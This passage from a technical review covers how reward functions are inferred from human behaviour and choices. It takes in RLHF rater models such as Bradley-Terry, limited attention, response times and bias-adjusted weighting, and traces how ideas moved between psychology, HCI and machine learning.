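The team also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The unknown reward was the position of the landing pad, a single number between 0 and 1. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The team trained a program to imitate all ten together and treated it as the true human. They tested a series of human models that mixed this program with a near-perfect player. The more a model resembled the program, the more accurately it located the pad.

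That result is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. The observer had to find only one number, and each model in the series was better because it contained more of the right answer. When psychologists add a bias to a model, however, the new model may fit better in some situations and worse in others. Milli's proof that a model can predict choices better but be worse at identifying what people want is a reason to expect exceptions.

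Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the error as a difference between reward numbers. A slight liking for curry and a slight dislike of it have similar numbers but call for opposite actions, while doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the person's preferences. Skalse and Abate also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

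Much of the disagreement comes from how many reward functions each side allows. If almost any reward on any square is possible, a small error in the model of the person can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. The same error causes only a small mistake if the observer already knows that the person is trying to land and only has to infer where. Improving the human model is therefore most useful when the observer already knows a lot about what the person might want.

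Apart from the ten Lunar Lander players, the experiments in this section used simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain why real people are hard to use. To infer a person's true reward function from their behaviour or answers, researchers must first assume how the person's biases affect both, which is what the experiment was supposed to test. Giving people a goal, such as landing on a pad, avoids this circular reasoning, but only for goals that the experimenter supplies.

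## Human raters of language models

Many people who couldn't write a good summary of a court judgment can tell which of two summaries is better. AI developers rely on this ability when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show raters a question with two answers, ask which answer is better, and fit a reward function to the choices. They then train the language model to give answers that score highly.

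The use of human raters to train language models grew out of research on sequences of actions. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues learned rewards from people's choices between clips of an agent's behaviour, the kind of choice that Marklund and Van Roy later analysed. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used it to train models to follow instructions.

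To fit the reward function r, developers usually minimise this loss, summed over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer) ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Here σ gives the probability of the rater's choice under the Bradley-Terry model. If r scores the chosen answer 1 point above the other, that probability is 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. If r scores it 1 point below, the probability is 27 per cent and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards the opposite order. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that direct preference optimisation, a later method, has no separate reward model but keeps the same link between choices and rewards.

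The default model of a rater is the noisy choice rule for two options, almost as Bradley and Terry published it in 1952. It leaves out what psychologists have since learned about attention, false beliefs and context. Some of those findings matter less here. For example, the red bus and blue bus problem arises only with three or more options, and a rater sees two. But the model still assumes that a single score for each answer explains every comparison, and that an even split between raters means two answers are equally good.

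### Close or hidden

Raters may also split evenly because they didn't notice a large difference. Xing models this by writing the log odds that a rater picks answer 1 over answer 2 as

η + β × (R₁ − R₂).

R is the reward that a rater would give after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β varies between pairs of answers and is close to zero when the difference between the two answers takes much effort to see. The default η covers anything that sways raters regardless of R, such as the order of the answers or their format.

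The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of the information it requires. A higher cost means a lower β, as with mental effort in Jarrett and colleagues' framework. Xing treats the formula as an approximation because the derivation is exact only under special conditions.

Suppose two summaries are almost equally good, with a reward difference of 0.1, and raters can easily compare them, so β is 1. In another pair, one answer cites a court case that doesn't exist. The true reward difference is 2, but checking the citation takes ten minutes and few raters do it, so β is 0.05. The log odds, β times the reward difference, are 0.1 in both cases, so 52.5 per cent of raters pick the better answer. The Bradley-Terry model therefore estimates the same small reward difference for both pairs, and training a language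 model on that estimate penalizes it only slightly for inventing a court case.

Making up for inattentive raters takes many more choices. Suppose an analyst knows β and wants to tell which of two answers is better with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. Xing's lower bound implies that the analyst needs at least 4 choices if β and the true difference between the answers are both 1. If the rater is a tenth as attentive, so that β is 0.1, the analyst needs at least 325 for the same difference.

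If raters favor concise answers by default, regardless of quality, the Bradley-Terry model can fit their choices perfectly, but the reward it infers will include conciseness.

### Three answers in the wrong order

Unequal attention can reverse a ranking even when there are no defaults and most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. One could imagine that A is long and technical, so raters skim it, while B and C are short and differ in one obvious place. The last column uses ε = 0.4:

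| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Log odds | Raters who pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |

No set of scores can reproduce these log odds. If A is ε above B, and B is 5ε above C, then A should be 6ε above C, but the raters' choices put it only ε above. The Bradley-Terry model has to compromise. When ε is small and each pair appears equally often, an answer's fitted score is a third of the sum of its log odds against the others:

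- A: (ε + ε) / 3 = 2ε/3
- B: (−ε + 5ε) / 3 = 4ε/3
- C: (−ε − 5ε) / 3 = −2ε

(Xing sets C's score to zero, which gives 8ε/3, 10ε/3 and 0 and leaves the differences between scores unchanged.) B now ranks above A because raters can so easily see that B is better than C. At ε = 0.4, the exact fit predicts that 53 per cent of raters will prefer B to A, although 60 per cent actually prefer A. As in the canteen, the fitted scores follow the Borda count, because B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons and A wins 60 per cent. In the canteen this happened because customers had different tastes, but here every choice is based on the same set of true rewards.

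The result also depends on which pairs the developer shows raters. Without the comparisons between B and C, the model would rank A first and the other two equal second.

Following the majority on each pair would give the right order in this example. But a strong default can make the majority wrong, and there is often no majority to follow, because large RLHF datasets typically contain each comparison only once, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank*.

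A more flexible reward model would not solve the problem either. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. For any rewards and multipliers, setting each default to the observed log odds minus β × (R₁ − R₂) fits the data exactly. If defaults are ruled out, the choices determine only which option in each pair has the higher reward. Rewards of 200, 1 and 0 would fit the choices above as well as 2, 1 and 0 do, with smaller multipliers for the pairs that include A. This is a small-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's result about bias and preference.

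### Votes on chatbots and judgments of angles

Xing looked for signs of unequal attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If one score per model explained the votes, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A would add up to zero, apart from chance. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Departures from this zero-sum pattern accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds. In votes simulated from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a single score, the average was 2.5 per cent, and a share as high as 4.2 per cent was very unlikely (p = 0.008).

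The result is good evidence that no single score per model fits the votes exactly, though the misfit is tiny. It is weak evidence about attention. Xing notes that pooling votes from different questions and people could also produce loops. A model that is good at code and bad at poetry might beat one rival and lose to another just because people asked different things in the two matchups. The result also weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

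A 2017 perception experiment shows attention more directly, because the experimenters knew the right answers. Over 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. How much a given difference between the bars affected choices varied sixfold from person to person. Looking at one bar a second longer than the other was associated with about the same increase in the odds of choosing it as a full step in quality, although people may also look longer at the bar they have already decided to pick.

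The time people took to choose also gave much more information than the choice itself about how much closer one bar was. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer. It carried only 0.0001 bits about how much closer that bar was, compared with 0.035 bits for the response time.

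### What a quick choice reveals

Psychologists have long used response times to study decisions. In the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, a person collects noisy evidence about two options until it clearly favours one. The running total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a rate v, the difference in reward, while random noise pushes it up and down. When the total reaches a, the person picks one option, and when it reaches −a, the other. A cautious person has a higher a. The model gives

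P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)) and average time = a · tanh(av) / v.

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2a, so anyone who ignores the times is back with the standard model of a rater. For a = 1:

| Difference in reward | Picks the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

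When the difference grows from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change but the average response time halves. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips alone don't show which products they almost bought, but a slow skip suggests some interest.

Li and colleagues estimate preferences by dividing the average choice (counting one option as 1 and the other as −1) by the average response time, which gives v/a. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to three existing datasets, then simulated the participants answering questions while a program searched for their favourite option in a limited time. The program made fewer mistakes when it used response times. In separate simulations, response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when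 preferences were weak.

That ratio requires the average time for a question, which is hard to estimate if nobody answers the same question twice. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore train on the squared error

[ Y − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t ]²,

where Y is the choice (1 or −1), T the observed time, t the predicted average time, r₀ a rough first estimate of the reward difference, and r the final one. The middle term corrects for errors in t. Without it, a predicted time that is 10 per cent too short makes the estimated reward 11 per cent too large. With it, the error is only about 1 per cent, even if r₀ is also 10 per cent off.

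For reward functions that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the error from learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that their method avoids this. The method also did better on a large set of computer-generated images, but the choices and times in that test came from a simulation of the drift-diffusion model, which the method assumes.

Response times might also help when raters disagree. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that response times can reveal the average preference of a group of anonymous people, even if each person makes only one choice. Their estimator gives quick choices more weight than slow ones. In the earlier example of advice on paying for college, the minority who need information about a grant feel ten times as strongly as the rest. With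 a = 1, they would choose about eight times as fast, so their votes could outweigh the majority's. On real data about choices between payments at different dates, estimates from choices alone had an error that more data did not remove, and the new method avoided it.

Kaufmann and colleagues ran the only test here with real raters of language models, and the results were discouraging. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot answers. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to order the differences in reward the same way, with the largest first. Comparing times only within a group, such as one rater's answers, avoids treating a fast reader as someone with strong opinions. ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model using 61 to 83 per cent of the data when the times were simulated, but it performed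 poorly with the real times from MultiPref.

The method worked when it sorted the comparisons by how many of four raters agreed instead of by response time. It then scored 3 percentage points higher than the Bradley-Terry model on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were misleading because MultiPref's raters also had to grade and justify their choices. A simpler task might give better results, but Echenique and colleagues point out that the standard datasets don't yet record response times.

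Careless raters are another difficulty, because a single quick choice can't distinguish them from careful raters with strong preferences. A careful rater with a = 1 and a strong preference of 4 takes 0.25 units of time on average, and so does a careless rater with a = 0.5 and a mild preference of 0.5, who settles for much less evidence. Repeated choices would tell them apart, since the careless rater picks the better answer only 62 per cent of the time. Echenique and colleagues assume in their main results that everyone has the same a.

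It is also unclear whether response times can separate close comparisons from those where the difference is hidden from the rater, as Xing hopes. In the experiment with the bars, people could see the difference. A rater who can't tell that a court case is invented gathers no evidence against it, however long they take, so in the drift-diffusion model the comparison looks the same as a true tie.

### Lowering β when an answer looks biased

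Some mistakes are easier to recognise from a rater's answer than from the rater's behaviour. In Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem, people read about a woman who was a politically active student. Most judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When raters make this mistake, the reward model trained on their judgments learns it too.

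Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, respond by giving each comparison its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

D is the probability, as judged by another language model, that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ sets how high D must be to lower β, and k sets how sharply β falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a D of 0.1 gives a β of 0.98, and a D of 0.9 gives 0.02. A comparison with a β near zero has almost no influence. Because D depends on the chosen answer and not just the question, a rater who gets the Linda problem right still counts fully.

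The team tested this on questions written to trigger biases. For each question it paired the correct answer with a biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. It then trained a reward model on these labels and used that to train a language model. On the larger dataset, CogBias, the results were:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (the original language model) | 42.4% |
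| β fixed at 1 | about 1.7% |
| β adjusted for bias | 67.6% |

Adjusting β makes such a difference because, with three biased labels for every correct one, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if β for the correct label is more than three times β for the biased ones. This is impossible when β is fixed. On a smaller dataset, the method scored 49.2 per cent, compared with 9 to 10 per cent for a fixed β. It also beat the original model by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not statistically significant.

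The labels were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real raters make such mistakes. The results also depend heavily on the judge. When biased and correct labels were equally common, a fixed β gave 47.9 per cent correct answers and the adjusted β gave 82.7 per cent. Evenly split labels contain no information about which answer is right, so the improvement must have come from the judge. For individual biases, accuracy rose by more than 80 points for the 21 that the judge recognised over 85 per cent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four where its recognition rate was close to chance.

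Reinterpreting raters' choices is useful where there is a correct answer and the judge knows it. It is harder to justify for matters of taste or caution, where the judge would be deciding which of people's wishes to ignore. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for the Linda problem but weaker for biases such as risk aversion, where the choice may be what the person wants.

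### Changing the question instead of the model

Researchers can also change how people answer so that their choices fit the model better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a game about a delivery van crossing a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50. Participants learned these rewards and then compared pairs of short paths. The team tried to make them judge the paths either by partial return, the points earned within the path, or by cumulative advantage, how close each move came to the best one (the team uses the term "regret" for the same quantity with the sign reversed).

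One group saw the relevant number next to each path. Another learned to calculate it. For a third, only the question changed. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", it was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The last column of the table shows whether the learned rewards led to near-optimal play more often than those from an untreated group:

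| Change | Target | Choices fit the target better? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the number | Cumulative advantage | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No |
| Training | Cumulative advantage | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Cumulative advantage | No | Yes |
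| New question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Cumulative advantage | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the number works best, but it requires already knowing the rewards, so it is only a demonstration. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effect is hard to predict. In a version of the game with random jumps, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where a path would leave them. The only significant shift was towards cumulative advantage, which was not the target. The groups that trained or saw a new question had only nine or ten people each.

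The case for changing how raters judge is that no model of them will ever be exact, and even an exact one might be too complicated to learn from. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately asking raters different questions. For example, partial return ranks winning a lottery above losing it, while cumulative advantage counts buying the ticket as a mistake. A system given the question each rater answered could learn both facts.

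But one result from the same study favours changing the model. In the new game, untrained people's choices fitted cumulative advantage better than trained people's choices fitted partial return, so switching to cumulative advantage would have produced a closer fit than the training did. Switching would not help with false beliefs, however, because cumulative advantage assumes that the viewer understands the game.

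Influencing raters can also remove information from their answers. Someone who would normally reject a path because it leads to a dead end may ignore the dead end when asked about immediate outcomes. In the experiments, the instructions did not change what participants wanted, because the team had assigned the rewards. With real preferences, the instructions might affect the preference itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system.

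The difference between partial return and cumulative advantage largely disappears for a single chatbot answer, because there is no sequence of steps to judge, so these findings matter more for language models that carry out long tasks. For single answers, Xing's analysis suggests using the interface to raise the attention multiplier by making important differences easier to see. A rating page could highlight where two answers disagree, or check automatically whether a cited court case exists. Developers can apply a better model of the rater to choices they have already collected, which they can't do with a better interface. But if raters never noticed that the case was invented, no model of the rater can learn this from their choices.

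## How the ideas travelled and which were taken up

Psychology, HCI and machine learning share several authors, and their papers, grants and reference lists show how ideas moved between the fields. A shared author is weak evidence, because someone can work in two fields without carrying ideas from one to the other. A citation is stronger evidence, and the strongest is a model component built in one field and reused in another.

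### From a hill to a donut shop

Ideas from psychology reached reward inference most directly through Joshua Tenenbaum's group at MIT, which developed inverse planning. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) modelled how people judge whether one agent is helping another up a hill or getting in its way. A helper wants someone else to succeed, so the observer has to consider the goals of both. Tenenbaum, Noah Goodman and Owain Evans were among the paper's six authors.

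Evans and Goodman later worked with Andreas Stuhlmüller on the 2016 paper about temptation and false beliefs. They cited *Help or Hinder* and treated IRL and Bayesian inverse planning as two names for one approach. They took hyperbolic discounting from psychology and economics, and the distinction between naive and sophisticated planners from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. The authors, citations and equations can all be traced to the source fields, which is strong evidence of transfer.

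WebPPL, a programming language that Goodman and Stuhlmüller had created, made the transfer easier. A researcher writes a program that simulates a person making choices, and the software infers the settings that probably produced the observed choices, so the researcher doesn't have to derive a new inference algorithm. Two short functions describe the tempted walker, and changing the delay in one line turns a naive walker into a sophisticated one.

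A model that is easy to write can still be slow to run. Evans's team checked every combination of settings, so six unknown numbers with ten possible values each would require simulating a million people, and two more unknowns would raise that to 100 million. The method therefore suited small problems, such as a small town with a few restaurants.

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Evans worked, announced an online book that teaches readers to build such models and run them in a web browser. Evans and Stuhlmüller wrote it with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, with some funding from the Future of Life Institute. On its page *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines recommends the book alongside Goodman and Tenenbaum's textbook. Students of AI and of psychology could therefore learn from the same code.

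### What engineers ask for

A second route began with requests from engineers. Ho and Griffiths, both at Princeton, describe engineers emailing or knocking on the door to ask for the latest model of human behaviour, in a format that fits easily into a control system. They have to reply that no such model exists. Their 2021 review, written for robotics and control engineers, explains why and suggests what to use in the meantime.

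An engineer needs a model that is accurate and also works in new situations. Expected utility theory, which assumes that people choose whatever has the best average outcome for them, applies to any situation but is often wrong. The long list of biases psychologists have documented since the 1970s is more accurate case by case, but an engineer can't use it to predict which bias will matter in a new setting.

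Competitions to predict people's choices between gambles show how the balance depends on the amount of data. In the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition, eleven numbers described the payoffs and probabilities in each pair of gambles. Entrants learned what share of people had chosen each gamble in 90 pairs, and had to predict the shares for others. Ho and Griffiths report the results of this and two later comparisons:

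| Pairs of gambles to learn from | What predicted best |
|---|---|
| 90 | A model built from heuristics that psychologists had identified |
| 210 | Fairly generic machine learning, which beat the psychological theories |
| About 10,000 | A neural network with no psychological theory built in, equalled by a mixture of classic theories |

With only 90 examples, a flexible program finds many chance patterns, and a good theory rules most of them out in advance. With 10,000 examples, the data can rule them out instead. Theory still helped, because the mixture of classic theories reached high accuracy much faster than the unrestricted network.

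The analysis of the 10,000 pairs, by Peterson and colleagues, also shows how to combine the two approaches. Expected utility theory makes the probability of choosing a gamble proportional to

exp( Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ) ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u is how much the person values it. Prospect theory replaces pᵢ with a distorted probability π(pᵢ). Tversky and Kahneman had picked formulas for these curves, but Peterson's team had neural networks learn the shapes from the data.

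The restricted networks may be more useful for reward inference even where they predict less well. Unlike the unrestricted network, they separate u, an estimate of what people value, from π, which one can treat as a bias. However, this separation depends on the theory being right, and the competitions tested only predictions, in a narrow task where the payoffs were known.

Ho and Griffiths describe a similar compromise for the Moral Machine, an online survey with over 10 million answers about which pedestrians a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid a collision. Agrawal and colleagues trained an opaque model on the answers and used it to find what a simple model was missing. They improved the simple model until it predicted people's answers about as well as the opaque one, and could then see which features of the situation had influenced people.

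### Praise for beginners

Some psychological findings have gone all the way into a learning algorithm. In the experiment in which people praised a beginner for a move but criticised an expert for the same one, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues concluded that people's feedback resembles the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q is the value of making move a and then playing as usual, and V is the value of playing as usual from the start. If a move is worth 5, a beginner whose usual play is worth 2 gets +3, and an expert whose usual play is worth 8 gets −3. The team built this into COACH, an algorithm that learns from human feedback, and other researchers extended it to deep neural networks. Mark Ho worked on both the psychology and the algorithm, so the algorithm did not depend on an engineer coming across the psychology research.

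Ho and Griffiths also proposed "inverse resource rationality", in which an observer assumes that people choose well given limited thinking, and reasons backwards from their choices. Ho's later work on drivers' attention, with New York University and the Toyota Research Institute, is an example. In that paper, Banerjee and colleagues ask why IRL still assumes that people are nearly optimal after half a century of evidence against it. They answer that the assumption gives algorithms that work at scale and in new situations, and that until recently no general theory of people's limits could do the same. This plausibly explains the slow uptake. Their own method does not estimate rewards, so it has not yet changed what IRL assumes.

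### Taxis, cursors and routines

Ideas also moved from IRL into HCI, often through Brian Ziebart. His Carnegie Mellon home page lists a doctorate in machine learning under the roboticist Drew Bagnell and the HCI researcher Anind Dey, then a research post at the university's Human-Computer Interaction Institute. In 2008 the taxi research appeared at both an AI conference and UbiComp, a conference on computing in everyday surroundings. The UbiComp paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, used trips by 25 drivers to predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of an unfinished trip.

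Predicting a cursor's target is much like predicting a taxi's destination. Some interfaces make an icon easier to hit, for example by enlarging it as the cursor approaches, but this requires predicting which icon the user wants. Simple methods are often wrong when many icons are close together. In *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell (2012) treated earlier cursor movements as approximate solutions to a control problem and used what they learned from them to predict the targets of new movements.

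A simplified version shows the principle. Suppose that each centimetre of movement has a penalty of 1, and that users mostly take short paths. Then, roughly,

P(target | movement so far) ∝ P(target) × exp(distance from start − distance remaining).

The cursor starts 10 centimetres from both "Print" and "Delete", which are equally likely. After a short movement, it is 6 centimetres from "Print" and 9 from "Delete". It has moved 4 centimetres closer to "Print" and 1 closer to "Delete", so their scores are e⁴ and e¹, and the user is 95 per cent likely to want "Print". People watching the aliens in the maze reasoned in much the same way.

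Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models*, noticed that training an inverse optimal control model to explain users' movements can make it worse at identifying their targets. Suppose a user wants to select "Print". One model gives the user's movement a probability of 0.30 if the target is "Print" and 0.29 if it is "Delete", while another gives 0.10 and 0.01. The first model explains the movement better, but it gives "Print" only a 51 per cent chance of being the target, compared with 91 per cent for the second. Gaurav and Ziebart therefore trained their model to give the right target a higher probability, which improved its predictions in pointing tasks.

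Robotics researchers used the same kind of inference to share control with a person. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) had a robot estimate the user's goal from the history of their inputs and help before that estimate was certain. *Multimodal Target Prediction for Rapid Human-Robot Interaction* (Mitra, Patil and colleagues, 2024) used IRL for target prediction and appeared in the same conference series where Ziebart's team had earlier presented the cursor research.

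HCI researchers also applied IRL to habits. HCI's usual methods were unsuited to the large, unlabelled records that phones and other sensors produce (Banovic, *Computational Method for Understanding Complex Human Routine Behaviors*, 2018). Nikola Banovic, Dey and colleagues presented an alternative at CHI, the main HCI conference, in *Modeling and Understanding Human Routine Behavior* (2016). They used the by-products of an existing algorithm for predicting activities to model which situations lead people to which actions. On two datasets, the routines they found predicted people's actions and agreed with earlier research.

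One aim of this research was to help people improve bad routines. But to judge whether a habit like late braking is bad, researchers need a standard from outside the behaviour, such as accident records.

*Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rucker, Watson and colleagues, 2021) used inferred rewards to teach people. Players had 15 seconds to earn as many points as they could by touching targets with a cursor. The team measured how many targets they touched, without telling them. It inferred reward functions from a strong player and a weak one, then set the points for each target to match, so that a player who followed the points would move more like one of the two. Some groups improved significantly more than players whose targets all had the same value. Rucker and colleagues think of rewards inferred from people "simply as information about behavior".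 That information is enough to teach a game or enlarge an icon, because neither task requires knowing what someone really wants.

### From menus to a general method

The third route connected Antti Oulasvirta and Samuel Kaski in Finland with Andrew Howes in Birmingham. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues could not use the usual IRL methods on their menu data because those methods needed a precise record of every state and action. They used simulation instead, and this approach led to Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's general method, the clearest case of an HCI problem producing a new method of reward inference.

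Long computing times made the approach harder to use. Fitting the menu model with all four abilities took 37 hours on 100 processor cores, far too long for an interface that has to adapt while someone is using it. The hope in the 2017 menu paper was for interfaces that could work out a user's preferences, capabilities and intentions. In 2026, Zhu, Katt and Kaski estimated forgetfulness within a few dozen steps, but for simulated users whose goals they already knew.

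### Which ideas caught on

The table lists an early example of each idea in reward inference or a closely related task, and how far researchers had taken it by 2026.

| Idea | Source field | Early example | Use by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice rule | Psychology, statistics and economics | Ramachandran and Amir, 2007 | Standard in IRL and in training language models |
| False beliefs | Cognitive psychology | Evans and colleagues, 2016 | Research, with reward estimates tested mainly on simulated people |
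| Hyperbolic discounting | Psychology and economics | Evans and colleagues, 2016 | Research, including proofs of what behaviour cannot reveal |
| Feedback relative to skill | Psychology of teaching | MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017 | Learning algorithms, including deep networks |
| Limits of eyes and memory | HCI and cognitive science | Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017 | Estimates of ability, usually with known goals |
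| Prospect theory | Psychology | Kwon and colleagues, 2020 | Predicting choices, with a small robot trial |
| Limited planning | AI and psychology | Goal inference from partial plans, 2020 | Research, including tests on human chess games |
| Response times | Psychology | Li and colleagues, 2024 | Promising on laboratory choices, poor with real raters of chatbots |
| Limited attention | Cognitive psychology | Banerjee and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated drivers with known rewards |

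Only the noisy choice rule has become standard. It needs one parameter, works with any reward function, and doesn't require the researcher to know which mistakes people make. Most of the other models need extra data or much more computation, and a researcher has to decide in advance which bias to include. The table reflects published research, so it may miss methods that companies use privately.

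### Did HCI change reward inference?

The case for HCI's influence starts with Dey, who helped develop maximum entropy IRL, one of the field's most widely used methods. The links continued after 2008. Ziebart's page at the University of Illinois Chicago lists a National Science Foundation project on "purposeful prediction" with Bagnell, Dey, Tenenbaum and others. Grantome, a database of research grants, records $520,000 between 2012 and 2017 for MIT's part, which aimed to help robots anticipate what people will do. HCI also supplied practical problems, and the menu data led to a new method.

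None of this shows that HCI's models of users changed how IRL represents people. The first abstract on maximum entropy IRL, by Ziebart and colleagues, cites only two papers, both from machine learning. The method takes its central principle from physics and includes nothing like the eye movements or memory limits in HCI's user models. Ho and Griffiths cite more than 120 works but no papers from CHI. The work they cite that is closest to HCI is the 2014 paper on computational rationality by Lewis, Howes and Singh, published in a cognitive science journal. In the slides for their 2016 paper, Evans and colleagues name behavioural economics and limits on thinking as sources of systematic error but do not mention HCI.

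Another possibility is that the fields developed similar models independently because they started from the same mathematics. Economists had already derived the equations of maximum entropy IRL separately. Computational rationality adapted an idea from AI, so HCI and IRL researchers could both have come to describe a person as an optimal planner with limits without copying each other. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (2021) may be another example. It models pointing as the solution to a control problem and provides software for fitting the model's parameters to recorded movements. This closely resembles IRL, but optimal control has its own long history in the study of human movement.

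Reference lists can understate influence, since people also learn from colleagues and conversations. HCI and psychology also overlap. Howes publishes in both HCI and cognitive science, so it would be unfair to credit computational rationality to psychology alone. Even so, parallel development explains the similarities between the models better than borrowing from HCI does. The evidence for psychology's influence is much stronger, because reward inference researchers cite its theories, reuse its equations and often work with psychologists. HCI's best-documented contributions are its researchers, its data and the problem of learning from click times.
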